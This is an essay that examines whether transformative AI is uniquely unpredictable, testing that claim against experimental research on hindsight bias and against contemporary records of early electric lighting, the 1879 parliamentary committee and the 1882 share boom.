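# Hindsight Bias and the Claim That Transformative AI Is Uniquely Unpredictable

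## The argument that AI is uniquely unpredictable

Writers often compare artificial intelligence (AI) to electricity, the mobile phone and the internet. Some say or imply that people could see roughly where those technologies were heading but nobody can see where AI is heading, so governments, companies and families need to plan for it differently. A school system or pension fund that accepts this argument has a reason to drop the methods it used for earlier inventions. The matter is far from settled. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) wrote that the fundamental question is whether AI is a normal technology at all.

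Spelled out, the argument has four premises.

1. **History.** Informed people could foresee, at least in outline, the success and the effects of electricity, mobile phones and the internet. *(Hindsight bias threatens this premise.)*
2. **AI.** Nobody can foresee transformative AI, even in outline.
3. **Difference in kind.** The gap comes from a source of forecasting error that earlier technologies lacked. If AI only made the old sources of error larger or faster, the difference would be one of degree.
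4. **Planning.** Ordinary planning for a new technology depends on outline foresight.

*Conclusion:* AI needs a different kind of planning.

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to judge it more foreseeable than it was. It bears on the first premise because everyone who looks back at the internet now knows how it developed. The remedy is to consult the forecasts, investments and disagreements that people documented before they knew the outcome. These records also guard against the opposite mistake of treating a few famously bad predictions as what experts in general believed.

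### The terms

"Transformative AI" has no agreed threshold, but it usually means AI powerful enough to change society at least as much as the largest past technological changes did. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) traces one definition to Holden Karnofsky, who co-led the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In 2016 he defined it as a future AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". His later *Forecasting transformative AI* describes it more loosely as AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". Other authors require only radical changes in welfare, wealth or power, and at least one includes any AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence.

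Which historical cases are relevant depends on how large a change must be to count as transformative. A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy comes to use, that keeps improving, and that leads to further inventions. Electricity is the standard example. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue that although electricity greatly changed daily life, it did not by itself change the nature of civilization as farming had, or shift measures of human well-being as sharply as the industrial revolution. Testing the first premise on electricity therefore means testing it on a smaller change than Karnofsky's 2016 definition requires.

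Superintelligence is a narrower idea than transformative AI and is defined by ability rather than impact. It means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or surpasses humans across a wide range of tasks. An AI system could transform society without being either.

### What a forecast is about

When a town decides to build a tram line, its residents can ask at least four questions about the line's future. The same four questions apply to any technology.

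| Forecast target | The tram | A technology such as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Will the line open, and in what year? | Will it work, and when? |
| Performance | How fast and how cheap will the ride be? | How good and how cheap will it get? |
| Adoption | How many people will ride, and how soon? | How many will use it, and how soon? |
| Consequences | What will happen to rents, shops and commuting? | What will it do to the economy and society? |

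An engineer might predict a tram line's opening date to within a few months but have no idea which shopping street will lose its customers. If someone asks ten years later whether the tram was predictable, the answer depends on which outcome they mean.

In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan similarly divides the path of a technology into methods and capabilities, products, early adoption, and adaptation. His example begins with large language models (the systems behind chatbots), moves to an AI code editor, then to individuals making simple apps with it, and ends with software that people tailor to themselves to an extreme degree.

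Someone who predicts one thing well may predict another badly. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote an essay on what 2026 would look like. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but judge his predictions about its social impacts wrong even in direction, and they report that he conceded the second point. This is only one essay by one forecaster, but the praise is more credible because Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Kokotajlo about most things.

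### Writers who set AI apart

The plainest statement of the premise that earlier technologies were predictable comes from Jim Covello, head of global equity research at Goldman Sachs. In an interview that Goldman Sachs (2024) published, he faced the objection that the potential of the internet and smartphones had been hard to predict early on, and he called that idea false. He said that as a semiconductor analyst in the early 2000s he had sat through "literally hundreds of presentations" about the future of the smartphone, and that much of it played out as the industry expected. For example, satellite navigation was not yet ready for phones, but the industry predicted that it would replace the clunky units in rental cars. He said of AI that "no comparable roadmap exists today."

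This is a twenty-year-old memory of a technology that succeeded, the kind of evidence that hindsight bias can distort. The interviewer had also asked about transformative potential, but Covello answered with a product feature, which concerns a technology's performance rather than its consequences. The phone industry could have known that handsets would contain maps without knowing how their widespread use would affect taxis, dating or politics. Later in the same interview, Covello listed virtual reality, the metaverse and blockchain as technologies that drew heavy spending and found few uses. AIwire's *Is the GenAI Bubble Finally Popping?* (2024) added 5G to the disappointments. Those industries presumably gave presentations too, so the first premise needs evidence that a listener at the time could tell the good roadmaps from the bad ones.

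Covello argued that AI was unlikely to earn back its cost, and he did not draw the conclusion about planning either. He has since become more positive about AI's capabilities and adoption but more doubtful about its returns. In 2024 he said that even basic summaries often came out "illegible and nonsensical"; by June 2026 he was saying "There are models today that are terrific" (Fortune, 2026). In Goldman Sachs' *Will the corporate investment in AI pay off?* he described consumer adoption of chatbots as "spectacular", and the bank cited a Stanford estimate that generative AI had reached about 53 percent adoption within three years. According to Goldman Sachs' *The AI Investment Boom* (2026), however, he thought the economics looked more questionable than they had two years earlier.

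The historian Yuval Noah Harari comes closer to making the whole argument. In a Talks at Google (2018) interview, he was asked what a father should teach his small daughters. He replied that nobody knows what the world will look like in 2050, and that this is "really the first time in history" that we do not know which skills to teach the young. His answer implies the historical premise that earlier parents knew what to teach. It also includes the AI premise, although Harari attributed the upheaval to AI and biotechnology together. He therefore recommended emotional intelligence, mental stability and the ability to reinvent oneself, which amounts to a different kind of planning.

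Harari's "first time" claim is doubtful for the last century. In the same 2024 publication, Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs cited research by David Autor and colleagues, who found that 60 percent of today's workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940. Parents in 1940 could not have prepared their children for those specific jobs. But they could still teach reading and arithmetic, which remained valuable, so the finding weakens Harari's claim without refuting it.

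Five years later, Harari made a different claim that readers could easily mistake for the earlier one. According to Fortune (2023), he told a London audience that AI is "fundamentally different from anything we've seen in history" because it is the first tool that can make decisions by itself. This claim concerns what AI does and implies nothing about how well anyone foresaw the printing press.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes a different claim, about how AI systems behave. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) calls them "inherently unpredictable" because engineers train a system to reach a goal without telling it how, and so cannot reliably determine what actions it will take. An operator would face this problem even if they knew exactly when the system would arrive, how well it would score on tests and how many people would use it. Aguirre is willing to forecast arrival. He cites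 measured relations between computing power and capability, along with forecasters who gave AGI, by some definitions, a 50 percent chance of arriving within two to five years. He fears that the systems' behavior, and therefore its consequences, will be unpredictable, and his remedy is to refrain from building superintelligence. His argument does not depend on earlier technologies having been easy to foresee.

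### Writers who place AI among earlier technologies

Even people who compare AI with electricity mostly do not find it predictable. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, count even transformative general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet as "normal". In their later guide, they add that a normal technology can still be unpredictable. They argue that powerful technologies from the automobile to social media have had surprising social effects because such effects arise from the way people and technology interact. They note that AI companions surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many people had predicted as imminent did not happen. They write that AI's social impacts in three to five years are "anyone's guess", even if capabilities do not improve.

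In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) argues that no one at the start of printing or of fossil fuels had much idea of the changes to come, and that no one is good at predicting even the medium-term outcomes of radical technological change. He recommends "radical agnosticism", in which every specific scenario for AI, including extinction, is unlikely. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* objected that people can be ignorant of a technology's long-run effects and still know its immediate ones. The commenter's example was an engineer who can say with some confidence that a certain reactor design might melt down. Cowen allows that people can predict the short term "albeit imperfectly", so the dispute is over whether catastrophe from AI would be a short-term or a long-term effect.

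The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski contradicts Covello. In a book extract published by Built In as *Could AI Achieve Superintelligence?* (2024), he writes that no one can imagine the long-run unintended consequences of language models, any more than people could imagine how the internet would change their lives when it went public in the 1990s. Covello and Sejnowski both lived through that decade, but they have opposite memories of how much people foresaw. They disagree partly because Covello was thinking of products and Sejnowski of fake news and echo chambers. The rest is a question of fact, and the claim that no one predicted something needs checking as much as the claim that everyone knew it.

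Even people who agree that AI's arrival was foreseeable can disagree about whether it is a normal technology. *AI is not normal technology*, a LessWrong reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that the arrival of something like today's AI was predictable but denies that this makes AI normal.

### Two camps, and the views of history behind them

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Mark Fisher and John Severini (2025), of Georgetown University's government department, think that these disputes depend less on the technology than on how people picture history. They sort the participants into two camps by whether they expect AGI to transform society. Transformationalists expect continued AI development to have a profound effect, while skeptics doubt that it can or will. Each camp has a strong and a weak wing. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, a strong transformationalist, treats the transformation as destiny.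 The philosopher Nick Bostrom, a weak one, thinks it is likely if present trends continue and superintelligence proves feasible. Weak skeptics also make long-range forecasts but expect AI to follow a different trajectory. Strong skeptics, including the philosopher Margaret Boden, hold that such forecasts are meaningless or not worth making.

According to Fisher and Severini, three questions divide the camps: whether something non-biological can be intelligent and whether we would recognise it, over what span of time it is reasonable to predict technology, and whether innovations will grow faster than the bottlenecks that slow them. If bottlenecks grow faster, progress stagnates. If the two grow at the same rate, growth is steady. If innovations grow faster, the result is the runaway progress that Kurzweil expects.

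Their best evidence is Kurzweil's long quarrel with the forecaster Theodore Modis, whose research supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's own book. Kurzweil sees exponential growth in the record. Modis sees the middle of an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. The mathematics shows why data alone may not separate them. A standard S-curve has the form

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))),

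where K is the ceiling, r the growth rate and t₀ the midpoint. Well before the midpoint this is almost exactly K·e^(r(t − t₀)), a plain exponential. Early data can reveal r, but a low ceiling that is close fits them as well as a high one that is far off. The forecaster has to bring a view about the ceiling from somewhere else. Modis ran into the difficulty himself in 2005, when he fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72 percent. Fisher and Severini put current use in the United States at about 92 percent. Even in 2005, then, with the internet already in most American homes and offices, an expert in this very method misjudged how far it would spread.

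Fisher and Severini are persuasive about curves that run over centuries. They are less persuasive when they describe the debate as having no scientific answers, because several claims they collect from the skeptics are measurable, such as the estimate that research productivity halves roughly every 13 years. Findings like that can move a person from one camp to the other. Their camps also don't match views on predictability. The writer Vernor Vinge, an early strong transformationalist, was certain of the outcome but said that the path to it could not yet be predicted, while Boden is skeptical of long-range forecasts in general.

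### If the historical premise is false

If records from the time show that hardly anyone foresaw what electricity, mobile phones or the internet would do, then the first premise is false, and AI is not the first technology to surprise people. The conclusion may still be true. If ordinary planning requires foreseeing AI in outline, and nobody can do that, then ordinary planning will fail for AI whether or not people foresaw the effects of electricity. Aguirre's reason for thinking AI different in kind would also still hold, because electric generators do not choose their own means to an end.

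After the first premise, the fourth is the most vulnerable. If societies adopted electricity and the internet without foreseeing the results, then at least some of their ways of coping did not depend on foresight, and those might work again. How well they coped and what lesson to draw are separate questions. Cowen, Narayanan and Kapoor all believe that earlier generations could not see what was coming, but Cowen concludes that "we should take the plunge," while Narayanan and Kapoor want institutions that can react quickly to harms nobody predicted.

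## Hindsight bias: what the experiments show

Memories like Covello's and Sejnowski's are poor evidence of what people expected at the time, and since the 1970s psychologists have been measuring how inaccurate such memories are.

### Knowing the ending

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, first published in 1975) reports an experiment in which Israeli students read short descriptions of events they were unlikely to know about. One passage described the British campaign of 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only some 12,000 men, but they fought bravely on ground that suited their raids, while the older British commanders were used to war on the plains. The students had to assign probabilities totaling 100 percent to four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Each of four other groups also read a final sentence that presented a different outcome as true, so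 three of the four read a false ending.

These are the average answers of the students who took the test in English, with 20 students in each group:

| Outcome | Students who read no ending | Students who read that this outcome happened | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| British victory (true) | 33.8% | 57.2% | +23.4 points |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% | +17.1 points |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% | +15.7 points |
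| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% | +14.7 points |

False endings raised students' estimates of how likely those endings had been nearly as much as the true one did. Whether students believed the British or the Gurkhas had won, they thought that victory had been the most likely result, though the same facts cannot have made both most likely.

Fischhoff ran the same test on a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and on two patients in psychotherapy, and he gave two of the four events to a second set of students. That made 24 comparisons, and the shift was in the same direction in all of them. It ranged from 3.6 to 23.4 points and averaged 10.8, so the Gurkha figures are relatively high. On average, reading that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds students gave it, and the effect was stronger for outcomes that had looked unlikely. But only 2.1 percent of the students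 who read an ending called it certain.

Students' beliefs about the outcome also affected which facts they thought mattered. One sentence in the passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. In a Hebrew-language run of the test, students rated its relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale if they believed the British had won, and at 4.11 if they believed the Gurkhas had. Fischhoff compares this to the historian R. H. Tawney's complaint that historians make the existing order look inevitable by "dragging into prominence the forces which have triumphed".

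Judging an outcome more likely after learning that it happened is not necessarily a mistake. A student who learns that the British won may have good reason to think their position was stronger than it looked. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, give the example of an urn that holds an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. After two draws of each color, the chance of blue on the fifth draw seems to be 50 percent. If the fifth ball is blue, it is reasonable to think the chance had been somewhat higher. Similarly, the success of the internet is some evidence that conditions in 1990 favored it.

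Fischhoff's second experiment tested this defense. He gave 80 other students an ending and told them to answer as they would have "had you not known what happened". Their answers were still 9.2 points closer to the ending, on average, than those of students who read no ending, and this shift was not significantly smaller than in the first experiment. In a third experiment, 94 students who knew the ending guessed how students at other universities, who did not know it, had answered. Their guesses shifted toward the ending by 8.7 points. This third result is the most relevant to the premise that informed people could foresee the internet, because that premise is also about what other people knew.

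The effect in the second experiment varied between events. The Gurkha campaign, which had produced the largest shift in the first experiment, now produced almost none. Students who read that the British won gave that outcome a 29.8 percent probability, against 29.4 percent among students who were told no outcome. For two of the other three outcomes, students who were told the outcome rated it slightly less likely than students who weren't. Fischhoff could see no reason for this except sampling error.

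### Misremembering one's own forecasts

Before President Richard Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the probability of 15 possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao Zedong at least once, or the United States and the Soviet Union agreeing on a joint space program. After the trips, they unexpectedly asked the same students to recall their own estimates, and then to say which of the events had happened.

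When the gap was about two weeks, 67 percent of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. When it was three to six months, 84 percent did. The bias was much weaker for events they believed had not happened. Only 57 percent of students mostly remembered giving those events lower probabilities than they had, which could easily be chance. If memories of technology follow this pattern, people will exaggerate how promising the successes looked more than they exaggerate how hopeless the failures looked.

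The original forecasts were mostly well calibrated, meaning that events happened about as often as the stated probabilities implied. The exception was at the bottom of the scale, where 10 percent of the events that students had given no chance happened, as did 16 percent of those they had put at 5 percent. When the students later recalled their forecasts, they remembered almost no such surprises.

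Fischhoff and Beyth described how misremembering a forecast could hinder someone who wants to be better prepared next time. Suppose she gave an event a 30 percent chance, was unprepared when it happened, and now remembers having given it 50 percent. If she resolves to be ready for anything with a 50 percent chance, she will be just as unprepared for the next event she puts at 30 percent.

Making a forecast beforehand did not protect students from hindsight bias. Those who had made forecasts before the trips showed about the same bias as those who had made none and were asked afterwards what they would have predicted. A forecaster who wants to know what she used to think therefore has to check a record of her forecast instead of relying on memory.

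### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a review of the research, separates three components of the bias. Suppose a woman told a friend in 1994 that the internet was probably a fad.

- **Memory distortion** ("I said it would happen"). She now remembers having been fairly keen on it.
- **Inevitability** ("It had to happen"). She thinks that with cheap computers and a telephone line in every house, the internet was bound to spread.
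- **Foreseeability** ("I knew it would happen"). She thinks that she could see it coming.

Researchers can test for memory distortion by comparing what people remember with what they wrote down. For the other two components, they have to ask people how far they agree, for example, that no different outcome was possible. One component can occur without the others, although Roese and Vohs admit that the evidence for this is still sparse. Someone who perfectly remembers her own bad forecast can still believe that the outcome was inevitable. Memory distortion can also affect only people who were there, whereas a historian born in 2000 made no forecast of the early internet but can still find its rise inevitable.

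According to Roese and Vohs, hindsight bias is stronger when people have a better story to explain an outcome, and even a surprising outcome can come to look obvious once they have found a cause for it. This is a problem for the history of technology, which most people learn as stories about inventors who overcome an obstacle. People can accept that many causes might combine to produce many different results in the future, but they tend to trace a past result to one or two causes and overlook the role of chance.

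Motives also affect hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs suggest that after a bad outcome, people who felt in control tend to say they could never have seen it coming, while bystanders tend to say they knew. The owner of a chain of record shops ruined by the internet, for example, has a reason to insist that nobody could have known, but his former customers don't. Two sincere people can therefore give opposite accounts of how foreseeable the same change was.

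People may also misremember when they became confident of an outcome. In an experiment that Roese and Vohs describe, participants watched a sequence of events and repeatedly estimated how likely a certain outcome was. Afterwards they correctly remembered the pattern in which their confidence grew, but placed each increase earlier than it had happened. The sequence lasted less than a minute, so the experiment is weak evidence about memory over decades. If the same error does occur over decades, an analyst who first heard a convincing case for maps on phones in 2006 could sincerely remember hearing it in 2002.

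Part of the bias may be a side effect of learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, a replication study, builds on a finding by Groß and colleagues (2023) that people who learned the true values of some objects misremembered their earlier guesses about them but made better guesses about similar new objects. Someone who misjudges how obvious the internet's rise was in 1993 may still have learned something useful about how networks spread.

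### How large the bias is

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 95 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.39, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.36 to 0.42. Here d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary within a group. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.39 means that the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65 percent of the people who do not know it. With no bias, the figure would be 50 percent.

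In an earlier review, *The hindsight bias*, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 (a d of about 0.35), which they called small. In both reviews, the largest effects came from almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real events and case histories, which are more like the history of a technology.

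In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment of Fischhoff (1975) with 890 people and found a larger effect, d = 0.60. They also repeated an experiment from Slovic and Fischhoff's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (1977), on how people judge the results of scientific studies, and found an effect of 0.40 among 608 people. But in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, Seda and colleagues (2025) tried the same Fischhoff experiment on 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a combined d of only 0.12 across their comparisons. One failure does not outweigh 95 studies, but the spread from 0.12 to 0.60 for what is supposed to be the same experiment is a good reason not to apply any single estimate to a new subject.

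The typical effect is also too small to settle the historical question by itself. If the bias adds about ten points to how likely an outcome seems to have been, it can make a toss-up look like a mild favorite, but it can't easily make something nobody imagined look like something everybody expected. The experiments justify discounting Covello's memory somewhat when he says that the phone industry had a roadmap, but he may still be right.

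### What reduces it

*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's look back at the field, reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might help.

Roese and Vohs have more faith in "consider the opposite", a technique in which people explain how events could have turned out differently. In one experiment, physicians learned a patient's symptoms and the correct diagnosis. Those who first had to give a reason for each rival diagnosis showed less hindsight bias than the others, though they still showed some. Two or three alternatives work best. People asked for ten struggle to find them and take the difficulty as a sign that the alternatives were never likely. For the internet, the exercise might mean explaining how closed commercial networks could have won.

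The evidence for such techniques is mixed. Guilbault and colleagues found that studies that tried to reduce the bias did not report smaller effects than other studies. Their average may combine useful techniques with useless ones, such as warnings, which would explain part of the disagreement. Even so, relying on a mental exercise would be unwise when a written forecast exists.

Expertise does not reliably reduce hindsight bias either. The 1991 review linked it to a smaller bias, but the 2004 review, with more studies and a tighter definition of an expert, found no relation. Roese and Vohs think expertise helps where feedback is clear and frequent. Skilled baseball players in a batting simulator, for example, saw at once where each ball went, and they misremembered their predictions less than novices did. Weather forecasters also get quick feedback, while stockbrokers and political experts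 get much less. Someone who forecasts what a new technology will do to society is worse off than a stockbroker, because they may wait twenty years for an answer and see only two or three in a career.

### Would-be founders

Most of this evidence comes from students and short texts. Cassar and Craig (2009), in *An investigation of hindsight bias in nascent venture activity*, studied people who had more at stake. They used an American survey that had screened about 60,000 people by telephone to find those who were starting a business. Interviewers first asked the founders how likely the business was to be operating in five years. Later they asked those who had given up what the probability had been, when they got involved, that their venture would become an operating business.

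The 198 founders who answered both questions had put their chances of success at 77.3 percent on average. After giving up, they recalled an average of 58.8 percent, a shift of 18.5 points toward the actual outcome. They had been serious about their ventures, and 92 percent had invested their own money. Founders with postgraduate education showed less bias, but age and experience of running a business made no detectable difference. Even after giving up, 86 percent thought that another attempt would have a better chance.

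The measurement has some weaknesses. The two questions differ, although the wording should have worked against the result, since the probability of becoming an operating business should be at least as high as the probability of operating in five years. The timing is a more serious problem, because a founder whose confidence grew between starting out and the first interview would be right to recall a lower figure for the start. Cassar and Craig also looked only at people who gave up. A group of successful founders would have shown whether recalled probabilities move toward the outcome or just fall over time. The median recalled figure was exactly 50 percent, and some people may have given that answer because they no longer knew.

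A single business is much narrower in scope than electricity or the internet, and none of the studies cited here measures hindsight bias about a whole technology. Roese and Vohs list research on labor disputes, terrorist attacks, medical diagnoses, elections and business startups, among other subjects. The closest topic to technology in Fischhoff's 2025 review is patent evaluation, in which an examiner who already knows the invention must decide whether it would have been obvious beforehand. A direct study would need, for example, people who wrote down forecasts about the web in 1993 and whom researchers could question again today. Without such a study, the experiments indicate the likely direction of the error for technologies but give little information about its size.

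### A worked example

In this invented example, a forecaster in 1983 gave a 5 percent chance that most households would own a certain device by 2013. It happened, and people looking back today say the chance in 1983 was about 50 percent. Another forecaster today gives some AI outcome a 5 percent chance.

| | The device | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the outcome was known | 5% | 5% |
| Probability that people assign in retrospect | 50% | not yet available |

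The two forecasters gave the same number, 5 percent, one for the device and the other for the AI outcome. The device seems ten times as foreseeable only to someone who compares the remembered 50 percent for the device with today's 5 percent for AI, and so compares hindsight about one technology with foresight about another. If the AI outcome happens, people in 2056 may well say that it had looked like an even bet in 2026.

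A jump from 5 to 50 percent is much larger than the shifts in Fischhoff's first experiment. Odds of 5 percent are 1 to 19, and doubling them gives a probability of only about 9 percent. That would still create a false gap, but a gap of less than two to one. The Nixon study allows for more. For events that students believed had happened, Fischhoff and Beyth fitted the line

remembered probability = 54 + 0.37 × original probability,

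with both in percent. On this line, people would remember a 5 percent forecast as about 56 percent. Some of the data points rest on five or fewer judgments, so the figure is rough. Ordinary forgetting also explains part of the rise, because a misremembered 5 has far more room to go up than down. But the corresponding line for events that students believed had not happened turns 5 percent into only about 10 percent, so forgetting alone does not explain most of it.

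The true 1983 figure for a real device might have been 40 percent, which would have made it easier to foresee than the AI outcome. Only a forecast from 1983, not the arithmetic, can rule that out.

### Famous failed predictions

Books and web pages that collect famous failed predictions distort the past in the opposite direction, by making experts look worse at prediction than they were. A typical entry pairs a technology that is now widely used with an eminent person who said it would fail. Compilers start with a successful technology and look for someone who doubted it, so they leave out the people who expected it to succeed and the doubters who were right about technologies that failed.

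Suppose 200 engineers gave an opinion on a new device, and 150 expected it to sell, 40 were unsure and 10 dismissed it. Someone who publishes only the ten dismissals can quote each one accurately and still make readers think engineers in general got it wrong, when only 5 percent dismissed the device.

Such a collection could include forecasts by the students who were asked about Nixon's trips. They said some things were impossible that then happened, and a compiler could print those answers without mentioning that the students' forecasts were mostly well calibrated overall. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would supply examples, because about five of every hundred events she puts at 5 percent should happen, and each of those five forecasts would look foolish if quoted alone.

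A short quotation can also misrepresent what was forecast. For example, an engineer might have said that a device would be too expensive to sell widely within ten years. Someone compiling a list of blunders can easily leave out the price and the time limit, and turn this into a prediction that nobody would ever want the device.

Hindsight bias helps make these lists funny. A reader who finds the outcome obvious thinks anyone who missed it must have been a fool, even if the doubter had sensible reasons, such as the lack of a network to connect the device to. Roese and Vohs report that the bias makes people judge those who failed to foresee an outcome more harshly, and Fischhoff called it "both unfair and self-defeating" to condemn people for errors that limited information made unavoidable. The same person can therefore believe both that anybody could have seen the internet coming and that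 the experts of the day were blind to it.

A genuine quotation from a mistaken expert proves that at least one informed person was wrong. It is evidence about experts in general only if we also know how many others made forecasts on the same question at the time, and how many of them agreed with the quoted expert.

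## Electricity, 1878 to the 1920s

Good records survive from the early years of electricity. Engineers argued about the new technology in lectures and before Parliament, and investors bet on it on the London stock market. Share prices are useful evidence because they reflect what many people did with their money.

### The gas panic

The only practical electric light in 1878 was the arc lamp, in which current jumps between two carbon rods. It suited streets and railway stations but was too harsh for a sitting room, where people burned gas. To compete with gas indoors, someone had to divide the current among many small lamps that people could switch on and off separately. Engineers called this the "subdivision" of the electric light.

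On 16 September 1878, the New York Sun's *Edison's Newest Marvel* announced that Thomas Edison, already famous for the phonograph, was solving the problem of electric lighting. Its headline promised "cheap light, heat, and power by electricity". Edison would not have a durable lamp for another year. On 7 October his London agent, Gouraud, reported a panic in gas shares (*Telegram from George Edward Gouraud to Thomas Alva Edison, October 7th, 1878*). Gouraud added that a large group of investors was forming but had not chosen an electric system, and he offered to publish a letter from Edison that would delay purchases until buyers could see Edison's system. The announcements that moved the market were therefore partly a sales tactic.

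The Times printed Edison's claim the next day. The London weekly The Spectator reported that many gas shares had fallen 5 to 10 percent by 12 October. It expected a revolution in lighting that would take "at least two years to complete".

In a longer article in the same issue, The Spectator judged Edison's claims one at a time. It was inclined to believe he had subdivided the light, although gas shareholders had relied for years on "quasi-scientific statements" that this was impossible. It doubted that his light would cost a twentieth as much as gas, and thought gas companies might sell electric light themselves. It dismissed his promise of a new source of heat and power as "dreams".

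The Spectator was right to doubt Edison's price forecast but wrong about power, which was the fastest-growing use of electricity by the early 1890s. Edison had made both the accurate forecast about power and the inaccurate one about price, so a reader in 1878 could hardly have known which to trust.

### Could the light be divided?

Some of the firmest doubters were specialists. In February 1879 William Preece, a leading British electrical engineer, worked through the mathematics in a lecture at the Royal United Service Institution and called subdivision of the electric light "an absolute ignis fatuus" (a will-o'-the-wisp). The engineer Paget Higgs, in *The Electric Light in Its Practical Application* (1879), thought that claims of indefinite division ignored the conservation of energy. The physicist John Tyndall was more cautious. At the Royal Institution in January 1879, he explained how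 hard the problem was and said he would rather see it in Edison's hands than his own.

There was a real physical difficulty. Suppose n lamps, each with resistance R, sit side by side on a circuit with voltage E, and the generator and main wires have resistance r. Each lamp then receives power

P = E²R / (R + nr)².

If R is small, the power per lamp falls roughly with the square of the number of lamps. If R and r are both 1 ohm, each of ten lamps gets about 3 percent of the power a single lamp would get. If R is 100 ohms instead, each gets 84 percent.

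Edison's solution was a hair-thin carbon filament with a high resistance, which needed less current and therefore thinner copper wires. The physicist George Barker later calculated that an area needing $100,000 worth of copper for Edison's lamps would have needed about $200 million worth for a low-resistance lamp from 1875. The pessimists were broadly right about the lamps that existed. Higgs wrote in his preface that he had raised no questions that previous practice could not answer. That is sensible for a handbook, but it excludes lamps that had not been built yet.

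Edison had a working carbon lamp by the end of 1879, and in January 1880 The Spectator reported that gas shares had fallen by nearly 10 percent in a week. The shares had recovered from the first panic when no lamp appeared, and *Heroes of the Telegraph* reports that people blamed Edison for that panic. The Spectator's *Mr. Edison's New Achievement* described shareholders as calmer this time. It expected "a very fair electric lamp from America" very soon, doubted that the light would cost as little as a fortieth as much as gas, and advised gas companies to try selling gas for heating.

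That was good advice. Gas companies did move into cooking and heating, and coin-operated meters brought them poorer customers. The number of gas customers in Britain tripled between 1890 and 1914. People who sold their gas shares in 1878 were right that electric light was coming but wrong about how soon it would hurt gas.

### The parliamentary committee of 1879

Hansard's *Lighting by Electricity* records that in the spring of 1879 the House of Commons appointed a committee to consider whether towns should be allowed to adopt electric lighting and on what terms gas companies might supply it. The chemist Lyon Playfair chaired the committee. Its *Report from the Select Committee on Lighting by Electricity* ran to about 250 pages, including the evidence.

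Lists of failed predictions often quote a British parliamentary committee of 1878 as saying that Edison's ideas were "good enough for our transatlantic friends" but unworthy of practical or scientific men. If the quotation refers to Playfair's committee, the date must be wrong, because that committee did not exist until 1879. A witness may have said something similar, but the physicist William Thomson, one of the most eminent witnesses, gave more optimistic evidence. He told the committee that a copper wire half an inch thick could carry 21,000 horsepower for 300 miles at 80,000 volts.

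Thomson was building on an earlier forecast, evidently by the engineer William Siemens. In 1877 Siemens had suggested that a three-inch copper rod could carry 1,000 horsepower about thirty miles from a waterfall. He recalled the forecast in a lecture of about 1883, printed in Scientific American Supplement as *Electrical Transmission And Storage Part 2*. Critics had thought the rod far too thin and doubted that electricity could handle so much power. By 1883 the French engineer Marcel Deprez had sent three horsepower 25 miles through telegraph wire, and Siemens calculated from this that his rod could carry about 4,000 horsepower. This comparison made his forecast look slightly better than it was, because Deprez used ten times the voltage Siemens had assumed. Siemens quoted the forecast from print, so his account of it does not depend on memory.

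The committee's chairman, Lyon Playfair, thought Edison worth his attention. Four months after the report, he wrote to ask whether the light was ready to be seen, because he wanted to visit before sailing home (*Letter from Lyon Playfair to Thomas Alva Edison, October 27th, 1879*).

### The boom and crash of 1882

British investors were enthusiastic by 1882, when 39 electrical ventures raised £2.2 million in cash from the public in London. Nearly half went to the Anglo-American Brush company, which owned the rights to an American arc-lighting system, and to the 16 firms that had bought regional rights from it. Edison raised only about £370,000 before 1886.

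The Economist warned about the boom while it was happening. On 20 May it reported that the stock market had valued Brush's paid-up capital of £238,000 at £1,721,000 four days earlier, and that this value had since fallen by £600,000. It called the electric light "very probably a great invention" and was willing to assume a vast future for it, but did not think this was a reason to expect the first companies to prosper. It pointed out that railways had changed the country too, yet railway shares had never returned to the prices of the 1840s mania.

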